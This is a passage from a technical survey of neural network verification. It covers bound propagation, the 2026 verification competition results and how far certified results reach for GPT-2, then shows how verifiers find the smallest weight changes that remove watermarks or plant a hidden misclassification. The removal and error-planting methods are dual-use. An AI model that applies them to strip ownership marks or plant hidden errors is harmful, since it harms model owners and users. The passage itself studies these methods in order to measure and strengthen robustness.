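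The choice of neuron matters, because splitting only the first one would have been enough. If it is inactive, y2 = h2, which is never negative. If it is active, setting α to 1/2 for the second neuron gives y2 ≥ 1.5·x2 ≥ −1.5. Splitting only the second neuron leaves the lower bound on y2 at −2.25 in both halves unless the tool also tightens the limits on z1. A common rule estimates how much each split would raise the bound and picks the split with the highest estimate. A more careful rule tests the few most promising splits with a quick round of bound propagation.

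A GPU can bound many open cases at once, since they differ only in their numbers. Using a single GPU, Xu and colleagues measured a speedup of about 30 times over a basic LP-based search. Later versions add *cutting planes*, linear inequalities that remove part of the relaxation without removing any real violation. Suppose the tool has proved the case "neuron 1 active, neuron 2 inactive" safe. In the MILP encoding, where a1 and a2 are 1 for active neurons, the inequality a1 ≤ a2 excludes exactly that case. In a large network, it excludes the case whatever the states of the other neurons, so the search never has to settle that pair of states again. Each cut gets its own multiplier, much like β.

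The 2025 version added Clip-and-Verify, which cuts away the parts of a case that cannot contain a violation and then tightens the hidden-layer bounds on what is left. Its developers report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that this more than halved both problem size and running time on one family of control problems.

Memory remains a constraint because standard implementations keep the weight matrices and the coefficients of all the linear bounds on one GPU. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) adapt two techniques used to train large models to get around this limit.

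### Zonotopes and star sets

Several rival tools push a set of values forward through the network instead of substituting backwards. A *zonotope* is a centre point plus a sum of fixed vectors, called generators, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. In the example the inputs are x1 = e1 and x2 = e2, with e1 and e2 in that range. Each unstable ReLU then becomes a sloping band with a new number for the error:

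h1 = z1/2 + 3/4 + (3/4)·e3
h2 = z2/2 + 3/4 + (3/4)·e4
y2 = (e1 + e2)/2 + (3/4)·(e4 − e3)

So y2 ≥ −2.5, which is a tighter bound than intervals give but a looser one than tuned CROWN gives. The shared numbers e1 and e2 record how the two neurons depend on each other, which intervals don't. But every unstable neuron adds a generator, and the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that tools limit the number of generators to stay fast. CORA and PyRAT are built on zonotopes.

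A *star set* also has a centre and generators, but any list of linear constraints may restrict the numbers that multiply the generators. It can therefore represent one side of a ReLU split exactly. NNV uses this to compute the complete set of inputs that violate a property, and ModelStar applies the same sets to changes in weights. However, computing an exact bound from a star set again requires solving an LP.

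### The 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues compared 13 tools in July 2026. Each team chose one of three rented machines of equal cost, two with a GPU and one with 64 virtual processor cores and no GPU. Ten tools used the same GPU machine. The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a timeout.

A correct answer earned 10 points, an incorrect one lost 150, and a timeout or "unknown" scored zero. The organisers then converted each tool's points on each benchmark to a percentage of the best tool's points, with a minimum of zero, and added up the percentages. The maximum total was 2,400.

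| Tool | Violations found (SAT) | Properties proved (UNSAT) | Total solved | Incorrect, or counterexample missing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,182 | 1,982 | 3,164 | 1 | 2,344.0 |
| Vibecheck | 1,161 | 1,947 | 3,108 | 0 | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | 1,093 | 1,586 | 2,679 | 0 | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 998 | 1,639 | 2,637 | 94 | 1,725.5 |
| NNV | 963 | 1,028 | 1,991 | 0 | 1,149.5 |
| CORA | 898 | 878 | 1,776 | 1 | 1,055.5 |
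| Bright | 1,022 | 1,026 | 2,048 | 0 | 1,000.5 |
| n2v | 1,045 | 632 | 1,677 | 0 | 984.5 |
| SuperSimple | 1,007 | 544 | 1,551 | 14 | 665.3 |
| ACT | 759 | 799 | 1,558 | 10 | 650.3 |
| nnenum | 695 | 683 | 1,378 | 58 | 489.3 |
| SobolBox | 355 | 204 | 559 | 2 | 450.8 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 254 | 955 | 0 |

The totals can be misleading because almost a third of the instances (1,080) come from a single benchmark of very small text classifiers. In the score, that benchmark counts no more than one with 12 instances, so Bright could solve more instances than NNV and still rank lower.

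SuperSimple is a basic tool that Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, entered as a baseline. It first looks for a violation with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly nudges an input in the direction that worsens the output while keeping it inside the allowed set. If that fails, it tries CROWN and then CROWN with tuned slopes. It never splits a case. It found 85% as many violations as α,β-CROWN but proved only 27% as many properties. Running without a GPU may explain some of the gap. Still, a standard attack seems able to find most violations in these benchmarks, while most of the proofs need more than one pass of bounds.

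Vibecheck came second in its first year. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using Opus 4.8. It combines methods already published for other tools, including zonotopes, star sets, MILP solving and tuned slopes, with a GPU-based branch-and-bound search that its developers describe as "maybe new". The same group's older tool nnenum, which runs without a GPU, solved fewer than half as many instances. An AI agent can evidently assemble a competitive verifier from known parts. Vibecheck's clean record in the table is only partial evidence that its UNSAT answers can be trusted, for reasons that apply to all of the tools.

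### Why parameter count misleads

The largest network in the competition was also one that α,β-CROWN handled completely:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Input dimension | Instances | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 18 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 | 32 |
| Image generators with a checking network | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 | 20 |
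| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 177 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 |

The lattice networks show the effect of input dimension. They have only two inputs, so a tool can cut the input square into smaller squares. Halving both sides gives four cases, and in a small enough square nearly every neuron is stable, however large the network is. Halving every side of a 3,072-dimensional box gives 2³⁰⁷² cases, so tools split neurons instead when the input is an image. The lattice networks are also smaller than their 67 million parameters suggest, because most of the weights are zero.

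In the VGG16 benchmark, the number of pixels that may change ranges from one to all 150,528. A query that lets only one pixel change has a very small input set, whatever the size of the network. The 18 VGG16 instances have a combined time limit of six hours, an average of 20 minutes each, whereas each vision-transformer instance has a limit of 100 seconds.

ACAS Xu, which took Reluplex days, is now easy. Three tools solved all 186 instances within a limit of 116 seconds per instance, and α,β-CROWN solved many of them in about two seconds.

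Unstable neurons can make a query harder without changing the function at all. Take a stable neuron whose incoming sum z always lies between 1 and 3, so that its output is simply z. The expression

2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

also equals z, but both of its ReLUs are unstable. The ReluSplitter benchmark uses a tool that rewrites networks in this spirit, producing an equivalent network whose property is harder to verify. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 of its instances, a mixture of originals and rewritten versions, while SuperSimple solved 52.

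A wider perturbation usually makes more neurons unstable and verification slower, but training can offset this. *Certified training* adds a penalty that depends on the network's bounds, so that the network learns weights for which quickly computed bounds are tight. Kaulen trained six image classifiers this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 properties of each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds. For two CIFAR-10 networks trained and tested for pixel changes of up to 2/255, 6.6% and 14.3% of the properties timed out. For the two trained and tested at 8/255, only 1.3% did. But the 8/255 networks had an accuracy of about 57% on unmodified images, compared with about 84% for the 2/255 networks, and the share of images with both a correct label and a robustness proof was about 35%, compared with 60–66%.

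Transformers are difficult for a different reason: splitting never makes their attention layers exactly linear. These layers multiply values that both depend on the input, then apply the softmax function, which contains exponentials. A ReLU becomes linear after one split, but a product or an exponential stays curved over any narrower range, so it still needs a relaxation however often it is split. The competition's vision transformers have just two or three layers, and their designers replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, to make them easier to verify.

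### How the instances were chosen

These success rates don't measure a verifier's chance of settling a randomly chosen image. For the vision transformers, the proposers removed every instance where a strong attack found a violation or a basic CROWN-like method could easily prove the property. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks also leave out images that basic CROWN can verify, so SuperSimple proved none of their 400 properties.

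The effect is clearest in the benchmark that Kaulen made from his six classifiers. About 5% of his original 60,000 queries had timed out. For the competition, he chose ten queries per network: two that α,β-CROWN had solved within 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three that timed out. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of these 60 queries, or 63%, a rate that mainly reflects how he selected them.

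The participating teams also vote on which benchmarks enter the regular track, and they may tune their tools to each benchmark. Tuning to individual queries is somewhat harder, because the VNN-COMP website asks proposers for benchmarks that generate instances from a random seed, and in 2025 teams had to fix their settings before the organisers published the final test sets. The organisers still aim to reduce tuning in future years.

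### How far to trust an UNSAT answer

The "incorrect" column mixes different kinds of failure. Agate's 955 errors came largely from a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples, so it reported violations without valid evidence. NeuralSAT made 86 of its 94 errors, and nnenum 54 of its 58, on the small text classifiers. Because a benchmark score cannot fall below zero, those 86 errors lowered NeuralSAT's total by only about 89 points out of 2,400, just enough to move it from third place to fourth.

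Undetected errors are a greater concern. The organisers don't know the right answer for most instances. If tools disagree, the tool reporting a violation has to supply a valid counterexample; otherwise the UNSAT answer stands. A false proof is therefore penalised only if another tool finds the violation.

SobolBox shows how weak this test can be. It samples inputs, searches for the extreme outputs, and answers UNSAT if it finds no violation. Its developer says these answers are unsound, yet 204 of them counted as correct and the tool received only two penalties. On the vision transformers, ACT reported UNSAT for all 200 instances and took first place, ahead of α,β-CROWN with 123. ACT may have a better method for these networks, but its 200 answers need independent confirmation. The proposers had already removed the instances in which they could find violations, and they warn that this version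 of the benchmark may not expose unsound tools. ACT also solved only a quarter of the CIFAR-100 instances and made ten errors elsewhere.

Benchmarks with known answers give better evidence. SAT ReLU encodes 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable logical formulas as networks, using a construction like the one in the proof of NP-hardness. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, answered all 100 correctly. SoundnessBench contains hidden violations, and SuperSimple, which relies on a standard attack, found none of them. α,β-CROWN found 45 but also gave its one incorrect answer here, while Vibecheck found 39 and made no errors. The penalty for that incorrect answer put Vibecheck first on this benchmark.

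*Testing neural network verifiers with known-answer problems* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) constructs instances whose answers can be calculated, and reports a programming bug and several problems with numerical tolerances in widely used verifiers.

Tolerances caused enough trouble in the competition that the organisers changed the rules in 2026. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small amount. If each input to the small network may differ from (3, 4) by at most 0.6666, the sum entering h2 is at least 2 − 3·0.6666 = 0.0002, so y1 cannot reach y2 and the answer is UNSAT. At the input (2.3333, 4.6667), which is outside the box by 0.0001 in each coordinate, the sum is −0.0001 and y1 ties with y2. A checker that tolerates the 0.0001 would accept this input as a counterexample, even though a proof of UNSAT is also correct.

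Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to satisfy its limits exactly. The organisers then run the network themselves, with a fixed version of standard software, and check the output. If the output meets the condition for a violation exactly, the tool gets full points and the counterexample can refute another tool's UNSAT answer. If the output misses by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets full points, but the counterexample can't be used to refute another tool's answer. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, since their reference run also uses rounded arithmetic. They list requiring proofs for UNSAT answers as a longer-term goal.

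### What 2026 results prove about language models

The competition's text benchmark, safeNLP, tests a classifier with about 4,000 parameters, which is far smaller than a language model. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers (an embedding), and the classifier then labels it, for instance as a request for medical advice or not. The verifier checks only the classifier, on inputs inside a 30-dimensional box around the embeddings of some rephrased sentences. The proof doesn't cover the language model, or any rephrasing whose embedding falls outside the box.

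Checking every possible text is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or word fragments) gives about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this by approximating a one-attention-layer transformer with a weighted automaton, a simpler kind of machine that existing methods can analyse. Their accompanying statistical test uses samples to determine, with a stated level of confidence, whether two models produce nearly the same distribution of texts.

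Two other studies work on GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) study individual attention heads. A head scores how relevant each token is to the current one, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Among other things, they check whether the token with the highest weight stays the same when every number in the input embeddings may change by up to ε. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so they can check this without bounding any exponentials. They use an extended kind of zonotope that allows products, which represents the multiplication inside the scores more precisely than linear bounds do.

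For queries about the weights themselves, they use the fact that the weights add up to 1. Suppose the first weight lies between 0.5 and 0.7, the second between 0.3 and 0.5, and the third between 0.2 and 0.4. Taken separately, these bounds allow the first two weights to tie at 0.5. But the first is at least 0.5 and the third at least 0.2, so the second is at most 0.3 and the first exceeds it by at least 0.2.

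In GPT-2's first layer, these certificates rest entirely on calculated bounds. Zhang and colleagues tested two first-layer heads that earlier research had identified as detectors of repeated words, using 60 prompts with a repeated name. At ε = 0.0005, they certified the top token of one head on all 60 prompts and of the other on one. At ε = 0.002, they could not certify either head on any prompt. They estimate that changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3–7% of the distance to the nearest replacement of a token. Regions this small normally contain no other sentence, so the certificates describe stability around one text and do not cover changes of wording.

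The guarantee is weaker for deeper layers and for the model as a whole. The method approximates the earlier layers by a linear function and needs a bound on the error. A provable bound exists, but in a small test model it was at least 75 times larger than the estimate from samples. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the sampled estimate, multiplied by a safety factor of 2 for end-to-end results on GPT-2. They found no counterexample in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model. This supports the safety factor, but sampling can miss the worst case, so these results are not proofs, unlike an UNSAT answer from a sound verifier.

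*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) uses the verifier CORA to bound how far sparse autoencoders and transcoders can differ from the language model layers they imitate. Researchers use these networks to interpret a model because their features can be labeled by people. The bounds hold for every point in a continuous set of layer inputs. In layer 1 of GPT-2, the typical certified bound for the sparse autoencoder was below 1 in every coordinate, which is about as much as the model's own values moved under the rephrasings tested. In later layers, both the certified bounds and the differences found by attacks were larger, so loose bounds alone do not explain the increase.

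Training with the verifier's bounds reduced the certified limit for a layer-6 autoencoder by about 90%. Even then, the bounds could guarantee a place in the top 20 for only two or three of its 20 most active features. The model's own sensitivity to small changes may partly explain this, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its predicted next token in 21% of cases.

Each of these guarantees applies to only one layer. Verifiers do not yet scale well enough to carry the set of possible inputs through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff build a new set at each layer from the values that rephrased inputs produce there. The separate guarantees don't combine into one for GPT-2 because nothing proves that each set contains every value that could reach its layer.

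NeuralSAT's developers are working on the missing step. The subtitle of *ZonoGPT* (2026), by Ladner and colleagues, describes it as a move "towards" an abstract domain for large GPT models. An abstract domain is a family of shapes, such as zonotopes, used to enclose sets of values. Neither GPT-2 study proves, without relying on samples, that the full model's next token stays the same when a synonym replaces a word.

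## Watermark removal: a verifier finds the smallest weight change

Goldberger and colleagues search over weight changes without building a new solver. They construct a second network whose inputs are the weight changes, and give it to an existing verifier. They tried the method on repairing an ACAS Xu network and on measuring how much tampering a *watermark* survives. A watermark here is an odd behaviour that a vendor trains into a network in order to recognise stolen copies.

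The modification problem is defined by a network N, a finite list of inputs, a condition on the labels of those inputs, and a bound δ. A solution is a network N′ with the same architecture that satisfies the condition and is within δ of N in the chosen norm. The *minimal modification problem* is to find the solution closest to N.

### Weight changes as inputs

Goldberger and colleagues let only one layer change, so that no unknown multiplies another. The layers before it keep their weights, so for a fixed input they pass constants to the changed layer. That layer's weighted sums are therefore linear in the weight changes, and the layers after it form an ordinary network with known weights.

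Take the small two-input network, fix the input at (3, 4), and let the four hidden-layer weights change by w1 to w4. The sums entering the hidden neurons become

z1 = 3·(1 + w1) + 4·(−2 + w3) = 3·w1 + 4·w3 − 5
z2 = 3·(2 + w2) + 4·(−1 + w4) = 3·w2 + 4·w4 + 2

These two lines are the first layer of the new network. It has four inputs, w1 to w4. Its weights are the old input values 3 and 4, and its biases are −5 and 2, the sums that the original network computed. The output layer stays as it was:

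y1 = ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2)
y2 = −ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2)

When all four changes are zero, the outputs are (−2, 2), as before. To check whether changes of at most δ per weight can produce label 1, the user sets P to "each of w1 to w4 lies between −δ and δ" and Q to y1 ≥ y2. If the answer is SAT, the user adds the returned values of w1 to w4 to the old weights to get the modified network.

A change that fits within one bound also fits within any larger one, so as δ grows, the answer switches from UNSAT to SAT only once, and binary search can find where. In the example, bounds of 1 and 0.5 give SAT, 0.25 gives UNSAT, 0.375 and 0.3125 give SAT, and 0.28125 gives UNSAT. After these six queries, the minimum lies between 0.28125 and 0.3125, and each further query halves that interval. The exact minimum, worked out by hand earlier, is 2/7, or about 0.286.

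The upper end of the interval comes with a modified network that anyone can run, but the lower end, which is needed to show that the change is minimal, depends on an UNSAT answer.

The search can also plant a wrong label. Papusha, Wu and colleagues (2020) used an SMT solver to adjust the weights of an MNIST network so that it misclassified one chosen image. They point out that the procedure could insert errors that are hard to find.

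### Several inputs, one weight change

A second input reaches the changed layer with different values, so it needs its own constants. For (4, 3), the two sums are

z1′ = 4·w1 + 3·w3 − 2
z2′ = 4·w2 + 3·w4 + 5

The variables w1 to w4 are the same as before, since the modified network has only one set of weights. Goldberger and colleagues therefore make a copy of the new network for each listed input, connect all the copies to the same weight changes, and submit them to the verifier as one large network.

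The condition Q can then combine the outputs of different copies. If both (3, 4) and (4, 3) must at least tie for label 1, the smallest bound is 1/2. If (3, 4) must tie but (4, 3) must keep label 2, the bound stays at 2/7, because lowering w2 and w4 by that amount leaves z2′ at 3, above z1′ at −2. A user can list both inputs whose labels should change and inputs whose labels should stay the same.

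The copies require a lot of computation. With 100 listed inputs and a hidden layer of 150 neurons, the query contains 15,000 ReLUs. The new network also has one input for every weight that may change, which means 117,600 inputs if every weight may change in a layer of 150 neurons connected to 784 pixels. Changing a later layer helps, since only the ReLUs from that layer onwards remain in the query.

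### The output layer as a linear program

If only the output layer may change, no ReLUs remain. For the input (3, 4) the hidden values are fixed at (0, 2), and the minimal modification in the L∞ norm is the solution of one LP:

minimise M
subject to
−M ≤ w5, w6, w7, w8 ≤ M
y1 = 0·(1 + w5) + 2·(−1 + w7)
y2 = 0·(−1 + w6) + 2·(1 + w8)
y1 ≥ y2

The solver finds M = 1, with w7 = 1, w8 = −1 and the other two changes at zero. The LP minimises M directly, so it doesn't require a binary search. Each additional input adds a few linear constraints.

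For a single input, a simple formula gives the smallest change. Suppose the network prefers label a to label b by a gap g, and the hidden values, none of which is negative, add up to S. Lowering every weight into a's neuron by M and raising every weight into b's neuron by M closes the gap by 2·M·S, and no other change of that L∞ size closes it more. The minimum is therefore g/(2·S), which is 4/(2·2) = 1 in the example. In the L1 norm, the smallest change can be reached by altering only one weight from the most active hidden neuron. Its size is g divided by that neuron's value, or 4/2 = 2.

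Goldberger and colleagues write that the absolute values in the L1 norm prevent them from encoding the problem as an LP, and they used a verifier that supports absolute values instead. However, a standard reformulation removes this obstacle. It adds a variable t for each weight change:

minimise t5 + t6 + t7 + t8
subject to −t5 ≤ w5 ≤ t5, and likewise for w6, w7 and w8

together with the same constraints on y1 and y2. Each t must be at least as large as the absolute value of its weight change, and minimising the sum pushes it down to exactly that value. This works only if making a t larger never improves the objective. The technical note *“Linear” Programming with Absolute-Value Functionals* states the condition: in a minimisation, no absolute value may have a negative coefficient. Here every coefficient is 1. Sotoudeh and Thakur use auxiliary variables of this kind to minimise the L1 norm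 in their own repairs.

An output layer that connects 150 neurons to ten labels has 1,500 weights. A verifier that treats each absolute value as a choice between two cases may have to split on every one of them, whereas commercial solvers routinely solve LPs with 1,500 extra variables.

### How the layer and the treatment of ties affect the minimum

The constraint y1 ≥ y2 accepts a tie, and the LP's solution is one: the outputs are (0, 0). The accompanying text in the paper describes the goal as making y1 *greater* than y2. In the output layer this makes almost no difference, but in the hidden layer it more than doubles the required change:

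| Layer that may change | Tie accepted | Label 1 strictly ahead | Label 1 ahead by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | more than 1 | 1.025 |
| Hidden | 2/7 ≈ 0.286 | more than 5/7 ≈ 0.714 | 0.721 |

When only the hidden layer changes, y1 is ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2) and y2 is its negative. Switching off the second neuron takes a change of 2/7 and makes both outputs zero. For the network to output label 1, the first neuron must also become active, so z1 must rise from −5 to above zero. Changes of at most δ can raise z1 by at most 7δ, so δ must exceed 5/7.

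With a strict inequality, there is also no smallest change, only a limit that valid changes can approach. *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (Refaeli and Katz, 2021) avoids this by requiring the new label to lead by a small margin, such as the 0.1 in the last column. Someone repairing a network needs such a margin because rounding could break an exact tie either way. A vendor measuring how much tampering a label can withstand should count a tie as a loss.

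The hidden layer is the weakest point in this network. If all eight weights may change at once, the limits are still 2/7 for a tie and 5/7 for a strict win. If only the output layer may change, the limit is 1 in both cases.

### Watermarks as planted errors

The watermarks in the experiment follow the scheme in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018). The vendor picks 100 abstract images, gives each a random label, and trains the network on them along with the normal data. On CIFAR-10, a network trained this way from the start gave the assigned label for all 100 images, compared with 7 for a network without the watermark. Both networks classified between 93% and 94% of ordinary test images correctly.

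To prove ownership, the vendor shows the secret images and labels to a judge. The judge compares them with a cryptographic commitment that the vendor published earlier, which stops the vendor from inventing images after seeing someone else's network. The judge then runs the suspect network on the images. In the formal version of the scheme, the network is allowed to miss a fraction ε of the planted labels, where ε is the error rate allowed for a good network on ordinary inputs.

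An attacker must keep the network useful while removing the watermark, so setting every weight to zero is not an option. Adi and colleagues tested four kinds of fine-tuning. Watermarks included in training from the start largely survived. On CIFAR-100, giving the output layer new random weights and then retraining all layers badly damaged watermarks that had been added to an already trained network. Such tests don't show whether some other change would have worked better. A solver can help because it covers every change within a bound.

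Goldberger and colleagues call a set of watermarks δ-resilient if every network within δ of the original still gives every watermark its planted label. The definition covers changes to all layers. A set is not δ-resilient if even one label can change, but a vendor can still pass an ownership check when a fraction ε of the labels change. If ε is 3%, a vendor with 100 watermarks still passes after three of the labels change.

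### Removing one watermark from an MNIST network

They trained a network with 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 150 ReLU neurons, and ten outputs. It classified 97% of ordinary digits correctly and also contained 100 watermarks. For each watermark separately, they computed the smallest change to the output layer alone that would give the watermark a different label.

The distances ranged from 0.30 to 0.38 in the L∞ norm and from 21.56 to 35.91 in the L1 norm. Removing the most resilient watermark therefore took about 67% more change in the L1 norm than removing the least resilient. The L1 solution illustrated in the paper changes a single weight, by about 35. For the same watermark, the L∞ solution changes almost all of the 1,500 output weights, none by more than about 0.32. Measured in the L∞ norm, the L1 solution is more than 100 times larger than necessary.

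For every watermark, the modified network chose the label that had originally come second. Goldberger and colleagues list this among the interesting properties their analysis revealed, but it is inevitable when only the output layer changes. The formulas above divide the gap by a number that depends only on the hidden values, so the label with the smallest gap always requires the smallest change. Goldberger and colleagues conclude that a resilient watermark needs a large gap between its planted label and the next one. The gap must be large relative to the hidden values, because large hidden values let a small weight change close a large gap.

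The distance also depends on the scale of the weights. If a vendor multiplies the whole output layer of the small network by 10, every input keeps its label, but the outputs for (3, 4) become (−20, 20) and the minimum change rises from 1 to 10. Goldberger and colleagues propose using δ to compare watermarking schemes, but such a comparison is fair only if the weights have a similar scale.

### What removal does to accuracy

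They also measured how well each modified network still recognised ordinary digits, first after removing single watermarks and then after removing sets of them:

| Watermarks targeted | Norm | Average size of change | Average accuracy | Range of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 97% | – |
| 1 | L∞ | 0.34 | 87% | 86–88% |
| 2 | L∞ | 0.43 | 79% | 76–88% |
| 5 | L∞ | 0.79 | 59% | 47–80% |
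| 25 | L∞ | 1.86 | 9.5% | 0.3–41% |
| 100 | L∞ | 2.18 | 5% | – |
| 1 | L1 | 27.95 | 94% | 56–97% |
| 2 | L1 | 51.12 | 90% | 56–97% |
| 5 | L1 | 118.09 | 86% | 51–97% |

The smallest change that removed one watermark, measured in the L∞ norm, lowered accuracy by ten percentage points on average. This is evidence against the idea that small changes leave other behaviour alone. In the L1 norm the average loss was only three points, but one removal left the network with an accuracy of 56%. The range is probably wide because an L1 solution puts a very large weight on one or a few connections. Little else changes if the hidden neuron behind such a connection is rarely active on digits, but if it is often active, the new weight outweighs the other evidence.

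The L∞ figures partly reflect an arbitrary choice by the solver. Only the 300 weights leading to the first and second labels' output neurons affect whether the second label's score reaches the first's. The other 1,200 can change by any amount within the bound without increasing the L∞ size. In the small network, w5 and w6 likewise multiply a hidden value of zero, so the LP has equally good solutions with w5 and w6 anywhere between −1 and 1. These solutions give the same output for (3, 4) but differ on inputs where the first hidden neuron is active. Another solution of the same size might therefore have kept the accuracy above 87%.

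The method could have protected accuracy directly. Q may include inputs that have to keep their labels, and each ordinary digit included would add only nine inequalities to the output-layer LP, one for each rival label. The watermark experiment required only that the watermarks' labels change. Goldberger and colleagues conclude that 100 watermarks are sufficient for this network, because removing all of them makes it useless. The change they found does leave the network useless to a thief, since its 5% accuracy is worse than random guessing among ten digits. But a different change might remove all the watermarks and leave the network usable.

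### Five targets, eighty removals

In one run with the L1 norm, however, they targeted five watermarks and removed 80 of the 100 without significant loss of accuracy. They take this as a sign of hidden dependencies between the watermarks. Adi and colleagues had chosen the images and labels at random so that they would be uncorrelated and revealing some would give away nothing about the rest. But random images can still activate the same hidden neurons, so changing one neuron's outgoing weight can affect many watermarks at once.

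With 20 of 100 planted labels left, the network would fail an ownership check that tolerates only a few misses, though a vendor could choose a looser threshold. A network that picked among the ten labels at random would match about 10 of the planted labels on average, and 20 or more only about once in 500 attempts. The remaining watermarks are therefore still some evidence of copying, but far weaker evidence than a full set. The number of watermarks is evidently a poor measure of how hard they are to remove together.

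### Any other label

The condition "any other label" is not linear, because it is met when at least one of nine other labels scores at least as high as the current one, and an LP can express only one of these cases at a time. For a single watermark, one can solve nine LPs and keep the best result, or just use the label in second place. For five watermarks there are 9⁵ = 59,049 combinations, and for 100 there are about 10⁹⁵. Finding the true minimum then takes a MILP, with binary variables that select the new labels. *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (Bansal, Chiang and colleagues, 2022) describes the method of Goldberger and colleagues as based on MILPs, but the 2020 paper itself refers to an LP solver and doesn't explain how it handled the choice of labels.

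One of its figures suggests that the new labels may have been fixed in advance in the runs with several watermarks. One pair needed an L∞ change of 1.83, although no single watermark needed more than 0.38. If the solver can choose the new labels freely, any pair can be removed by lowering all the weights into the neurons of the two planted labels by M and raising all the other output weights by M. With a large enough M, each watermark moves to its best label outside the pair. For this to require 1.83, one of the two watermarks would need a gap to that label at least 4.8 times as large as its gap to the label in second place. That is possible, but fixed targets are a simpler explanation. If each watermark has to take the other's label and both activate similar neurons, the required weight changes largely cancel out, so a larger change is needed. The reported distances for sets of watermarks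 would then be upper bounds on the smallest change that moves each watermark to any other label.

### From an upper bound to a lower bound

Even the exact distances for single watermarks are only upper bounds on resilience as defined, because they cover only changes to the output layer, which contains 1,500 of the network's 119,100 weights. Finding a change of 0.30 there proves that the watermarks are not 0.30-resilient, but a much smaller change to the hidden layer might also remove one. In the small network, considering only the output layer would give a resilience of 1, while the true limit is 2/7. A vendor needs a lower bound, a guarantee that no change below some size removes the watermark, whichever weights it affects.

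Bansal and colleagues provide such a lower bound for ResNet-18, a much larger image classifier, without using a solver. They measure weight changes with the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) and define a watermark score that cannot change abruptly as the weights change. To compute the score, they add random Gaussian noise to all the weights, measure the share of planted labels that the noisy network gets right, repeat this many times, and take the median. If an attacker moves the weights by at most ε, the distributions of noisy weights before and after the attack overlap heavily, so the median cannot fall below a lower percentile of the original scores. With noise of standard deviation σ, that percentile is Φ(−ε/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For ε = σ = 1, it is roughly the 16th percentile.

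They estimate the percentile from 10,000 noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with high statistical confidence, not certainty. They also train the network under noise to make the watermark last longer, which lowered the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89.3% to 86.0%. With text printed over images as the watermark, the guaranteed score was 100% for changes up to 0.6, 51% at 1.0 and 5% at 1.2. The guarantee covers every weight in the network but applies only to the median score, and the vendor needs access to the suspect network's weights to calculate that score.

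To judge whether these distances are large, Bansal and colleagues searched for the most damaging weight changes of a given size. Changes at an L2 distance of 1.0 reduced the accuracy to 67.1%, and changes at 1.8 reduced it to 8.4%. The researchers argue that certifying a watermark beyond 1.8 would be meaningless, because such a network is no better than an untrained one. But 8.4% is the accuracy of the worst network they found at that distance, and a thief would look for an accurate one. Ordinary fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 moved the weights by 2.85 in its first pass through the data at a low learning rate, and by about 20 at a rate ten times higher, so it left the certified region before the first pass was over. The watermark often survived anyway, with a median score of 100% after 50 passes at either rate. In another attack, they trained the network to imitate its own outputs while a penalty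 pushed the weights away from their starting values, and the watermark score fell to zero.

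## 3M-DNN: changing several layers, and why that is harder

The distances in the watermark experiment are minimal only among changes to the output layer. A combination of smaller changes in several layers might have the same effect, but the encoding of Goldberger and colleagues can't be used to search for one. In their conclusion, they proposed breaking the network into smaller networks and changing one layer in each. Refaeli and Katz built a tool called 3M-DNN that does this.

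### Products of unknowns

Fix the input of the small two-input network at (3, 4) and let all eight weights change:

z1 = 3·w1 + 4·w3 − 5
z2 = 3·w2 + 4·w4 + 2

y1 = (1 + w5)·ReLU(z1) + (−1 + w7)·ReLU(z2)
y2 = (−1 + w6)·ReLU(z1) + (1 + w8)·ReLU(z2)

In ordinary verification, a linear program remains once every ReLU is fixed as active or inactive. Suppose that the first neuron here is inactive and the second active. Then

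y1 = −2 − 3·w2 − 4·w4 + 2·w7 + 3·w2·w7 + 4·w4·w7.

The last two terms multiply one unknown by another, and case splitting on ReLUs does not remove them. If three layers can change, products of three unknowns appear.

These products can leave gaps between solutions. Lowering w4 by 0.5 makes the outputs tie at (0, 0), and so does raising w7 by 1 while lowering w8 by 1. The change halfway between these two lowers w4 by 0.25, raises w7 by 0.5 and lowers w8 by 0.5. It gives outputs of (−0.5, 0.5), so the network still assigns label 2. A linear program has no such gaps, because every point between two of its solutions is also a solution. The ReLUs don't cause this gap, since neither neuron crosses zero between the two changes.

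### Choosing the values in between

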